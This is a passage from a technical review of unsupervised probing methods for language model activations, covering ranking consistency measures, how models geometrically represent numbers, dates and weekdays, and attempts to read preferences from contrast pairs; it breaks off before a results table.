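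Even a probe applied to pairs may satisfy transitivity for trivial reasons. Suppose the activations for a question about A and B were the sum of one vector for A in first place and another for B in second place. A linear probe's output before σ would then be f(A) + g(B). Swapping the countries gives f(B) + g(A), and the difference between the two is h(A) − h(B), where h = f − g. The probe therefore compares countries by their scores under h, which is transitive whatever f and g are. Transitivity constrains only the part of the activations that depends on both items jointly, such as a representation of whether the first country is larger.

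The pairwise version of CCR enforces neither rule. Two prompts for each of the 56 questions give 112 activation vectors in 768 dimensions, so a linear probe can generally produce almost any pattern of answers.

### Measuring inconsistency

The simplest measure of inconsistency is the number of circular triads. There is no need to check every triad. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, give a classical formula that uses only each item's wins minus its losses, written D:

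number of circular triads = n(n² − 1)/24 − (sum of D² over all items)/8

For eight items, the first part is 21. In a perfect ranking, the values of D are 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. Their squares add up to 168, and 21 − 168/8 = 0. If the probe makes one mistake and puts the smallest country above the largest, the largest country's D drops to 5 and the smallest's rises to −5. The squares then add up to 120, and 21 − 120/8 = 6, so there are six circular triads, one for each country in between.

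By contrast, a mistake about two neighbours in the ranking creates no circular triads. If the probe swaps the fourth and fifth countries, the result is still a transitive order. The number of circular triads measures whether the answers are consistent with each other, and many sets of wrong answers are, including a ranking in exactly the reverse order.

Counting triads also doesn't account for how confident the probe is. HodgeRank, Jiang and colleagues' method, can. One version uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0.5 and positive when p is higher. When a comparison comes from scores, p(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), so the log-odds are s(A) − s(B). In a cycle from A to B to C and back to A, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the log-odds sum to zero.

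Suppose a probe gives 0.9 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.7 for C over A. The log-odds are 2.197, 1.386 and 0.847, which add up to 4.43 instead of 0. To be consistent with the first two probabilities, the third would have to be 0.027.

The sum can differ from zero even if the answers form an order. If the probe gives 0.7 for A over C instead, A ranks first, B second and C third, but the log-odds still add up to 2.74. Given its confidence in the two smaller steps, the probe should have been more confident that A ranks above C. Greco and colleagues call the requirement that the answers form an order "ordinal consistency" and the stricter requirement that the log-odds sum to zero "cardinal consistency".

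HodgeRank then finds the scores that come closest to explaining the comparisons, using least squares. What remains is the inconsistent part. For the circular example, it splits the log-odds like this:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Explained by scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| B over C | 1.39 | −0.09 | 1.48 |
| C over A | 0.85 | −0.63 | 1.48 |

The best-fitting scores rank A first, C second and B third, although the probe gave B an 80% chance of being above C. The circular part accounts for 88% of the total sum of squares, so there is almost no reason to trust this ranking. Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the remainder as a certificate of reliability for the ranking.

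They also distinguish local from global inconsistency. In a long list, most of the contradictions may be within small groups of similar items. The order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items is then doubtful, but the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th can still be right. Global inconsistency arises when some comparisons are missing. Six items might form a ring in which each beats the next and the last beats the first, while every triad with complete comparisons is consistent. If a researcher has compared all the pairs, checking the triads is enough, because comparisons that are consistent in every triad can always be derived from a score for each item. A researcher who skips pairs to save computation has to check longer cycles too.

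Cycles aren't necessarily errors. A majority of voters can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a even though each voter ranks them consistently. Jiang and colleagues note that one person who judges by several criteria can also have cyclic preferences. A probe with a high remainder may therefore be mixing several concepts rather than picking up noise in the model's knowledge.

A researcher could also use the squared sum of the log-odds as a training penalty. For eight items, this would be much stricter than transitivity, since it reduces 28 free log-odds to seven independent differences between scores. But any eight scores satisfy it, in any order, so the search has the same problem as with a single-item probe. The penalty is also zero if every comparison has a probability of 0.5, so it needs a confidence term.

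### What each kind of scale determines

Measurement theory helps show what richer structure would add. It studies how numbers can represent facts, such as which of two objects is heavier, and how much those numbers could change and still represent the same facts.

| Facts that the numbers represent | Changes that still represent them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Any change that keeps the order, such as cubing every number | Mineral hardness on the Mohs scale |
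| Order, and which gaps are larger | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| What the numbers for combined items add up to | Multiplying by a positive number | Weight in kilograms or pounds |
| Log-odds of each comparison | Adding a constant | Chess ratings with a fixed unit |

An ordering doesn't determine distances. If the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.1 rank four countries correctly, so do 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the order doesn't show whether Brazil is closer to Russia or to Kenya. Comparing the gaps between scores narrows the possibilities, but it takes many items to reach an interval scale, where only the unit and zero point are left open. With four countries, the scores can still shift a little without changing which gap is larger. CCR's triplet loss compares gaps, but without data on which gap should be larger, so it doesn't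 give the scores an interval scale.

Additive structure can exclude some of the rearrangements that CCR's losses allow. Suppose a probe scores an apple 1, a melon 6 and a bag containing both 7. If the apple and the bag exchange scores, the fruits' scores add up to 13 but the bag's score is 1, which violates additivity. If the apple and the melon exchange scores, the fruits' scores still add up to 7. Additivity distinguishes the bag from its contents because the researcher knows what is in the bag, but it doesn't distinguish one fruit from the other. Adding a third fruit and more bags doesn't help if every combination appears, because the fruits can then exchange scores as long as the bags' scores change to match.

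These results show how precisely numbers can represent a relation once someone has chosen it. An unsupervised search starts without a chosen relation, so it could find a well-defined scale of price when the researcher wanted one of weight.

### Arbitrary features and the CCS loss

The argument about exchanging scores for rankings parallels the proof by Farquhar and colleagues that any way of answering the questions can satisfy CCS. Their first theorem covers any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" prompt and 1 − h for the "No" prompt has a loss of zero. The consistency term is zero because the two outputs add up to 1, and the confidence term is zero because one of them is 0. The probe's answer, which is the average of its "Yes" output and 1 minus its "No" output, is then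 h.

The second theorem shows that even an imperfect probe can be turned into any other classifier without changing the loss. The proof replaces both outputs p by 1 − p wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one. This flips the answer but leaves the consistency term unchanged, since p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 only changes sign. Farquhar and colleagues first had to correct the confidence term, which in the original loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ would also flip the answer, and it leaves even the original loss unchanged. The CCS loss therefore stays the same when outputs are swapped within any contrast pair, as does the CCR loss when they are swapped within any list.

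Farquhar and colleagues prove that such probes exist as functions, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. For CCR on a short list, counting dimensions shows that a linear probe can express them. Whether training finds them depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments in which they planted a prominent feature.

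One experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS then classified sentiment no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting weights. Principal component analysis and k-means also found the word.

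A more realistic version added a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may instead have detected only whether Alice's word and the answer at the end of the prompt were the same. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed a similar effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

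In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion about the text in question. In the prompt's examples, she classified texts by topic correctly, except that her dislike of capitalism led her to misclassify texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla learned to reproduce her wrong answers about companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate. The other two models didn't show this effect clearly.

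Farquhar and colleagues expect similar trouble for methods that add more rules. A model that predicts text written by many people benefits from representing what those people believe, and each person's beliefs are roughly as consistent as the truth. The same reasoning applies to rankings. A fan's ranking of football clubs is as transitive as the league table, so transitivity can't distinguish the two. No published work appears to test CCR with planted opinions, such as a prompt in which Alice lists countries in the wrong order.

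Schouten and Bloem show how to check whether one feature stands out in contrast pairs. Their method finds a set of perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the two prompts in a pair oppose each other along each one. On Amazon reviews, the first direction's score was much larger than the rest. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the scores declined gradually, and the accuracy of CCS varied widely between random starts, averaging 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. A first score much larger than the rest shows that the data contain one dominant contrast, but that contrast could still be not the one being sought.

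In response to Farquhar and colleagues, Stoehr and colleagues argue that the criticism affects CCR less because they mainly want to predict well on ranking tasks, through consistent measurements across several prompts, rather than to discover knowledge. They also point to their tests on lists that the probe hadn't seen.

This is a reasonable defence of the benchmark results. If a probe ranks countries correctly, the ranking is useful whether the probe tracks size or something that happens to agree with it. The defence is weaker when nobody knows the right order, which is the situation that motivates unsupervised probing. Stoehr and colleagues could measure predictive performance because they had the correct rankings. Without those rankings, a researcher can't tell whether the salient feature in a list was size or fame. Success on unseen lists shows that the lists share a feature, but fame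 is also shared between lists.

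## How do language models represent quantities and orders?

Every order satisfies CCR's losses equally well, so a linear probe is likely to find the right one only if the activations make that order easier to reach than the others. Several research groups have mapped where years, populations, numbers and weekdays lie in activation space, mostly for reasons unrelated to ranking. A linear probe trained with labels can usually read these quantities, but one trained without labels also needs the quantity to account for much of the variation between the items.

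### Place and time

Linear probes can recover approximate locations and dates from a language model's activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of about 40,000 places, 38,000 historical figures, and 31,000 songs, films and books through the Llama-2 models, along with three other collections. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of each name to predict its coordinates or date. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² on held-out names was 0.91 for places, 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, and 0.89 for release dates. Small neural networks barely outperformed the linear probes.

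A high R² doesn't prove that the model itself has a scale. Suppose a model only has a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could learn each country's latitude from the labels, multiply each feature by that latitude and add up the results, which would place every city at the centre of its country.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries or centuries out of the probe's training data. For each name, they measured the share of names whose predictions landed closer to its true value than its own prediction did. Chance would give an error of 0.5. For death years, the error barely changed when the probe had seen nobody from that century, rising from 0.115 to 0.119. For places in an unseen country, it rose from 0.071 to 0.164, because the probes got the country's position relative to others roughly right but its coordinates wrong. The evidence for a real scale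 is therefore stronger for time than for place.

These probes were trained with labels. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the first several principal components of the activations separated different types of name, and that place and time needed more components. On a list of cities and lakes, a search without labels would probably find the difference between the two types first.

To find out whether the model uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in Llama-2-7b had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They held this neuron's activation at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19...". This changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

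### Birth years, populations and elevations

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested directions instead of neurons. For each numeric property, such as birth year, they asked Llama 2 questions like "In what year was Karl Popper born?" about 1,000 well-known people or places. They then used partial least squares (PLS), which resembles principal component analysis but finds directions that vary together with a target. PLS needs labels, and they used the model's own answers rather than the true values, so the directions also reflect the model's mistakes.

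In the 13-billion-parameter model, seven PLS components out of a possible 5,120 predicted the birth-year answers with an R² of 0.91. Elevation had an R² of 0.43, and the other five properties had values of at least 0.79. Principal components did much worse. Heinzerling and Inui report that 50 to 100 of them were needed, compared with 2 to 17 PLS components. A person's birth year is easy to read from the activations, but it isn't one of the main ways the activations for different people vary.

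They then pushed the activations for 100 other names along each direction, in 80 steps from strongly negative to strongly positive, and recorded the model's answers. Along one direction, the model's answer for Popper's birth year moved from 1880 to 2012 (the true year is 1902). The average Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same range as Kendall's tau, between the size of the push and the model's answer was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest property to read and one of the easiest to change, so a probe's accuracy does not reliably predict its causal effect.

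The answers didn't always change smoothly. The model's answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, jumped from 40,000 to 10 million after the first step, and larger pushes gave 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the last two numbers come up because they often appear in the training text as the populations of China and the world.

The directions also affected properties other than the ones they were named for. Pushing along a birth-year direction changed answers about death years, with a correlation of 0.68. Some overlap is reasonable, since people born later tend to die later, but in the 7-billion-parameter model the average effect on unrelated properties (0.53) was almost as large as the effect on the intended one (0.65). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.58 and 0.85. Heinzerling and Inui think the smaller model may use one general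 scale from small to large for several properties. Such a scale would make size hard to separate from population. It could also explain why a single CCR probe can rank lists about different quantities, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### The spacing of numbers

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test of finding a number scale without labels. They gave six models prompts that repeat a few numbers, such as "5=5", and end with a new number and an equals sign. The numbers came from 1 to 20 and from narrow ranges around powers of ten. They then ordered the numbers by the first principal component of the activations at the last equals sign. They chose the layer where this component explained the largest share of the variance, a choice that also requires no labels.

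| Model | Rank correlation, numbers | Rank correlation, letter strings | Share of variation, numbers | Growth of gaps, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 60% | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 44% | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 32% | 0.58 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 31% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 35% | 1.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 48% | 1.14 |

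In five of the six models, the direction of greatest variation ordered the numbers almost perfectly. Larger numbers have more digits, so AlQuabeh and colleagues controlled for length by replacing the numbers with random letters of matching lengths. In Mistral and Pythia, the direction of greatest variation ordered these strings nearly as well, so length could explain much of the result in those two models. It explains little in GPT-2 Large. The control is especially important for the numbers they chose, because a direction that only tracked the number of digits would order most of the pairs correctly.

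Llama-3.1-8B is the exception. Its first component, taken from a layer chosen without labels, covered 48% of the variation but had a rank correlation of only 0.41 with the numbers, so it mostly captured something else. The order could still be read from the model linearly, since a PLS probe trained on the numbers reached 0.93 in a different layer.

The last column of the table shows the factor by which the gap between successive powers of ten grows. This factor is 10 on an ordinary number line and 1 on a logarithmic scale. The growth factors are between 0.54 and 1.33, so these scales are close to logarithmic or even more compressed. The PLS probes gave factors from 1.15 to 14.87, probably because the labels pulled their scores towards even spacing. Labels can therefore help to find a model's scale but also distort the distances on it.

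AlQuabeh and colleagues didn't test whether changing the first component changes the model's output. They also needed labels for facts that the prompt doesn't state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best single partial least squares component had a rank correlation of 0.84 with birth years and 0.63 with populations. In Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation with birth years was only 0.03.

### Scales that bend

A linear probe can read a quantity even when its values don't lie on a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activations for each whole number a from 0 to 99 as a straight line combined with four circles:

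activations = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the matrix C using the known numbers. A point on the circle with T = 10 returns to its starting place every ten numbers, so its position gives the last digit. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and they call the full shape a generalised helix.

They tested the formula on addition in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the ones the formula gives for the right number. This raised the model's score for the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for their first nine principal components. Using the circles without the line raised it by 6.83. The line, which a ranking probe needs, therefore contributes little to addition.

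Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the first principal component of GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 was roughly linear in the number. When they included numbers up to 360, the component had a sharp break at 100, so a probe trained without labels might work well on two-digit numbers but fail on a list that includes three-digit ones.

Years also lie on a curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied the years from 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, one of the two models in the CCR experiments. They isolated the year information using a group of sparse autoencoder features that an earlier search had found without labels. They then linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path from 1900 to each point along these links. Ranking the years by this distance gave a Kendall's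 tau of 0.97. The only label the method needs is one endpoint, and it follows bends that a straight direction would cut across. Modell and colleagues didn't test whether changing the activations would change the model's output.

They suggest that models represent quantities along curves because this makes more calculations possible. If the activations contain z, z² and z³, the next layer can compute any cubic function of z with a weighted sum. Linear probes still work because a weighted sum can also recover z itself.

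*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) gives another reason why a model might represent a quantity along a curve instead of a straight line. The study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, which requires counting the characters since the last break. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Fitting 150 counts on a straight line would require either a very long line or gaps too small to distinguish reliably. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the activations much larger.

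Gurnee and colleagues first trained a dictionary of features without labels and found ten features that were each active over a different range of counts. They then used the known counts to define the six-dimensional space. To test it, they replaced the average activations for the true count with those for another count, in those six dimensions only. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

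Language models don't represent every ordered quantity with the same shape. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found clean one-dimensional curves when the current token alone determined the value, and more complicated or incoherent shapes when the model had to compute it from several positions or from meaning. Removing the directions they had identified sharply lowered the accuracy of probes, which shows where the information is but not whether the model uses it.

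Causal tests are also harder when a model represents a quantity along a curve. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from an interpretability company, describes a small model that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line from one car position to another, the predicted frames became garbled. When they followed the curve, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill. A model may therefore be using a quantity even if moving its activations in a straight line doesn't change the output as expected.

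### Days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found circular representations of days and months by grouping sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle in calendar order, and others did the same for months and for twentieth-century years. The search needed no labels, but a person had to recognise what each group represented, and Engels and colleagues first recognised these three by eye. They also ranked all 1,000 groups with an automatic score that measures whether a shape splits into simpler parts, and the three came 9th, 15th and 28th.

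The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components of a group, while the first measured how strongly the features were active, so a ranking based on the first component would have missed the circular order of the calendar.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They used labels to fit a circle to the activations, moved the point for Monday to that of another day, and replaced everything else in the activations with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer nearly as much as replacing all the activations in the layer. In layer 8 of Mistral, using the plane found by the unlabelled search had 78% of the effect of using a circle fitted with labels, though they still used labels to place the days within that plane. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered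 only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get.

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" is shifted slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then averaged the activations for each known weekday, fitted a closed curve through the seven averages and moved the activations along it. In an early layer, this changed the output little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

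The steps disappear closer to the output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits similar curves for weekdays, months, ages and letters in Llama 3.1 8B, and finds that distances along them closely match distances between the model's output probabilities. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the smooth changes for weekdays, but only when they changed a late layer. Continuous quantities may behave differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving along the curves for colour and temperature changes the model's descriptions smoothly.

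Gupta and colleagues also studied prompts that gave both a clock time and a day. The first principal component of the activations followed the hour, while the circle of weekdays lay in the second and third. Moving the activations halfway towards the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving them the same distance in the direction that separated late from early changed it by one to two hours. An unlabelled search for weekdays in these prompts would probably find the time of day instead.

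Activations for the same weekday were widely scattered across excerpts from web pages, mainly because each context shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shared shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. This supports CCR's practice of putting every item into the same sentence.

### Comparing two numbers

A model can have a curved scale and still use a straight one. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but the comparison relies on a single direction for each number. In layer 14, the model copies information about the first number to the position of the second, where the activations contain the sum

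x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are directions, and f₁ and f₂ give each number's position along its direction. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 compare the numbers within limited ranges and combine the results. After layer 15, a single direction encodes which number is larger.

Hindupur and colleagues found v₂ without labels, as a first principal component, but needed distributed alignment search for v₁. Changing the activations along these directions changed which number the model named. For example, when they copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activations carried the information that the first number was larger, but not the number itself. Hindupur and colleagues note that the model may also reach the same answer in other ways.

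This result suggests that a transitivity rule wouldn't help a probe that reads pairs from activations before the neurons in layer 14 act. Those activations are a sum with one part for each number, so transitivity excludes no probes. The rule could exclude some probes after layer 15, where the activations depend on both numbers jointly. This is an inference from the formula, since Hindupur and colleagues didn't train ranking probes.

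### Where an unlabelled ranking probe should work

Nobody appears to have run CCR on activations whose geometry was already known, so we can only infer how it would behave on each of these shapes. It should do best when the items are of one type, appear in the same sentence and differ mainly in one graded attribute. The first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variation, already orders numbers in most of the models that AlQuabeh and colleagues tested, and CCR's margin loss also favours directions with a lot of variation.

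Naming the attribute in the prompt, as in "The size of Russia is", may help to make it dominant, but the evidence is thin. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for a place's location before naming the place made little difference to their labelled probes. However, they read the activations at the name, whereas CCR reads them at the mask token, where the model has to fill in something about size. They also measured how accurately a probe could read the location, not how much of the variation in the activations the location accounted for.

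Curved scales should cause more trouble for an unlabelled search. A direction that preserves the order often exists, but the search may find one that captures a bend instead. With the number helix, for example, a direction within the circle for last digits would give 3, 13 and 73 the same score and could rank 18 above 21. Following the curve, as Modell and colleagues did, avoids this but needs many points. They used a hundred years as points, while a list of eight countries would be too short to show the curve clearly.

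On a circle, no direction gives the right order. If the seven days are evenly spaced and Monday counts as the first, the best direction orders 17 of the 21 pairs correctly, ranking the days Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Friday, Saturday. The worst direction gets only 12 pairs right, even if its ranking is reversed when that fits better. CCR's margin loss is the same for both directions, because turning the probe by a fourteenth of a full circle gives the same set of scores or its mirror image. On average, a direction orders 70% of pairs correctly, compared with about 63% for a random order scored the same way.

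The hardest problem to notice may be that a probe has found a different graded attribute from the intended one, such as fame or word frequency. Large countries tend to be well known, so a probe that tracked fame instead of size could get most of the pairs right. Its mistakes would be in pairs such as Kazakhstan and Switzerland, where the less famous country is more than 60 times as large.

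## Can a model's preferences be found from comparisons?

Researchers can tell from a model's activations which of two texts it judges better, without using labels. But the methods that work rely on the prompt's wording to specify which quality the model should judge, and they use little of the logic of preference. The logic of preference is stricter than the logic of size because it also covers gambles, but many quantities other than preference obey it too. Searching without labels would be especially useful for preferences, since nobody outside the model knows the right labels.

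### Preference axioms as losses

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated four axioms for rational preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 25% chance of a kayak and a 75% chance of a horse. Hänni proposed showing a model pairs of lotteries and searching for a feature that obeys the axioms.

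Let p(L over M) be the feature's value for a pair, with 1 meaning that the model prefers L and 0 that it prefers M. Write tL + (1 − t)N for a lottery that leads to L with probability t and to N otherwise. Here are the axioms, with one way of writing the loss terms that Hänni describes:

| Axiom | Requirement | Loss term |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model prefers L, prefers M or is indifferent | (p(L over M) + p(M over L) − 1)² |
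| Transitivity | L over M and M over N imply L over N | p(L over M) × p(M over N) × (1 − p(L over N)) |
| Continuity | If M lies between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M | p(L over M) × p(M over N) × (1 − p((1 − ε)L + εN over M)) |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into L and M doesn't change the preference | −q(L over M) × q(L′ over M′) |

In the last row, q = 2p − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1. L′ and M′ are L and M after mixing the same share of N into each.

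The completeness axiom gives the same penalty as antisymmetry does for size. The continuity axiom assumes that there is a tipping point, as Wikipedia's *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem* calls it. This point differs from case to case, but the loss term uses the same small probability ε throughout. Suppose someone prefers €10 to €5 and €5 to death. If ε is 1%, the loss term penalises these preferences unless the person also prefers a gamble with a 99% chance of €10 and a 1% chance of death to a certain €5. Hänni accepts that a fixed ε will sometimes be too large and hopes that this is rare.

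Independence means that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. The loss term is most negative when the feature answers both questions firmly and the same way. It is zero when the feature is undecided, so it also serves as a confidence term.

The difficulty, as Hänni points out, is that the expected value of any random variable satisfies all four axioms. A random variable here is anything that assigns a number to each outcome, such as the number of letters in its name. Suppose a feature always favours the lottery with more letters on average. Writing E for that average, mixing in N gives

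E(tL + (1 − t)N) − E(tM + (1 − t)N) = t × (E(L) − E(M))

Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, shrinks the difference between their expected values but keeps its sign, so independence holds. The other axioms hold because expected values are ordinary numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved the converse, that any preferences that obey the axioms amount to comparing the expected values of some utility, which assigns a number to each outcome. The axioms therefore exclude every feature that isn't an expected value, but they can't distinguish between those that are. With ten outcomes, choosing the zero point and the unit fixes two of the ten numbers and leaves the other eight free.

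A model is unlikely to average letter counts over lotteries, but it is quite likely to compute expected money and expected lives saved. It is also quite likely to represent the preferences of the user or of a text's inferred author. Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the model to make its own preferences more salient.

Hänni also describes a simpler search, for a score s on single lotteries. The score of a mixture of lotteries L and M should be the weighted average of their scores, so the penalty is (s(tL + (1 − t)M) − t × s(L) − (1 − t) × s(M))². Hänni thought this might find a direction for expected money in a model such as GPT-4, although the same objection applies. No one appears to have published results from either search.

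### Reading judgements from contrast pairs

A different method names the quality of interest in the prompt. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed models two texts and asked which was more coherent, or had more of some other quality. They made two copies of each prompt and added the start of an answer, so that one copy ended in "the more coherent summary is Choice 1" and the other in "Choice 2".

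The rest of the method follows the simpler variant of CCS, which uses the first principal component of the activation differences within contrast pairs as the probe. Maiya and colleagues read the last layer's activations at the final token, computed the component from a random half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

The experiments used 15 chat models from four families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral), with 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters, and seven datasets. Three datasets concern the quality of summaries or stories, and three test common sense, for example by asking which ending suits a story. The seventh, MT-Bench, compares chatbot replies.

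The unsupervised probes and the probes trained with labels both reached an F1 score of about 0.8 on MT-Bench. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. Human judges agreed with each other on about 80% of these comparisons, so the probes matched the majority view about as well as one could expect.

On the other six datasets, the unsupervised probes matched human judgements better than prompting did for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Maiya and colleagues kept the comparison fair to prompting by asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the answers. For text quality, they also asked for scores from 1 to 5. Within a model family, a probe on a small model almost always beat prompting a much larger one, which the CCR experiments had not shown.

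Probes trained on 5,000 labelled examples did better than unsupervised ones, especially on text quality, where human raters have their own standards. In the Gemma 2 family, the supervised probes also did better than fine-tuning the whole model on the same examples.

### One direction for every quality

Maiya and colleagues then tested each Llama 3.1 70B probe on the datasets it wasn't fitted on. For each dataset, the table gives the range of F1 scores across the five probes fitted on the other datasets.

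| Tested on | Task | Unsupervised probes | Supervised probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | Better news summary | 0.77 | 0.63–0.78 |
| SummEval | Better summary | 0.76 | 0.58–0.77 |
| HANNA | Better story | 0.70–0.71 | 0.59–0.71 |
| ROCStories | More fitting ending | 0.98–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| MCTACO | More sensible answer about time | 0.95 | 0.67–0.96 |
| CaTeRS | Earlier event | 0.78 | 0.62–0.77 |

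The unsupervised scores depend on the test and hardly at all on the data used to find the probe. A probe found by asking which of two events came first does as well on news summaries as one found on stories. The probes' directions are also similar, with most pairs of probes having a cosine similarity above 0.7, ignoring sign, which is arbitrary for a principal component.

This suggests that the search, though useful, finds truth again rather than coherence. It seems to find one general direction for whether the answer at the end of the prompt is right, while the prompt names the quality to compare. "The more coherent summary is Choice 1" is a statement, so a probe for truth can classify it. If this reading is correct, and one story in a pair is more surprising while the other is more coherent, the same direction should favour whichever story has more of the quality named in the prompt.

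Like the pairwise version of CCR, the method enforces neither antisymmetry nor transitivity, so the probe's judgements could be circular.

The supervised probes pointed in largely unrelated directions, with similarities centred on zero. Maiya and colleagues think that training on labels makes a probe learn the details of one task rather than the general feature. Overfitting could produce the same pattern, since this model's activations have 8,192 entries, more than the number of labelled examples. The supervised probes from ROCStories and MCTACO, whose answers are the most clear-cut, transferred about as well as the unsupervised ones.

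Whether the unlabelled search works at a given layer seems to depend on how salient the judgement is there. Maiya and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench test at every layer of the Gemma and Llama models. The supervised probes improved smoothly until about the middle of the network. The unsupervised probes stayed near 0.5, then jumped to about 0.8 at some layer in the first half, earlier in larger models. Before the jump, the supervised probes could already extract part of the judgement, but it was not yet the main difference between the two prompts.

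The models don't appear to need this direction to make their judgements. Maiya and colleagues removed it from the last token's activations at every layer while a model answered MT-Bench questions, and the F1 score changed by between −0.01 and 0.03. They suggest that other directions may carry the same information. They also note that the probe is applied when the prompt already contains an answer. It may therefore detect whether the model agrees with that answer, which could involve different features from choosing one.

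### Do models' judgements obey the rules?

A loss that enforces the logic of preference can only find a model's preferences if those preferences are roughly logical. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, defined three measures of this for answers to pairwise questions:

- transitivity: the share of random sets of K items whose comparisons contain no cycle
- order independence: the share of pairs for which the same item wins when the prompt lists the two in the other order
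- negation: the share of pairs for which the opposite question, such as which summary is less coherent, gets the opposite answer

Order independence is the same rule as antisymmetry of comparison, and the negation measure tests converses. Liu and colleagues applied the measures to ten models on three tasks. These are some of the results for the coherence of summaries, with K = 5, in per cent:

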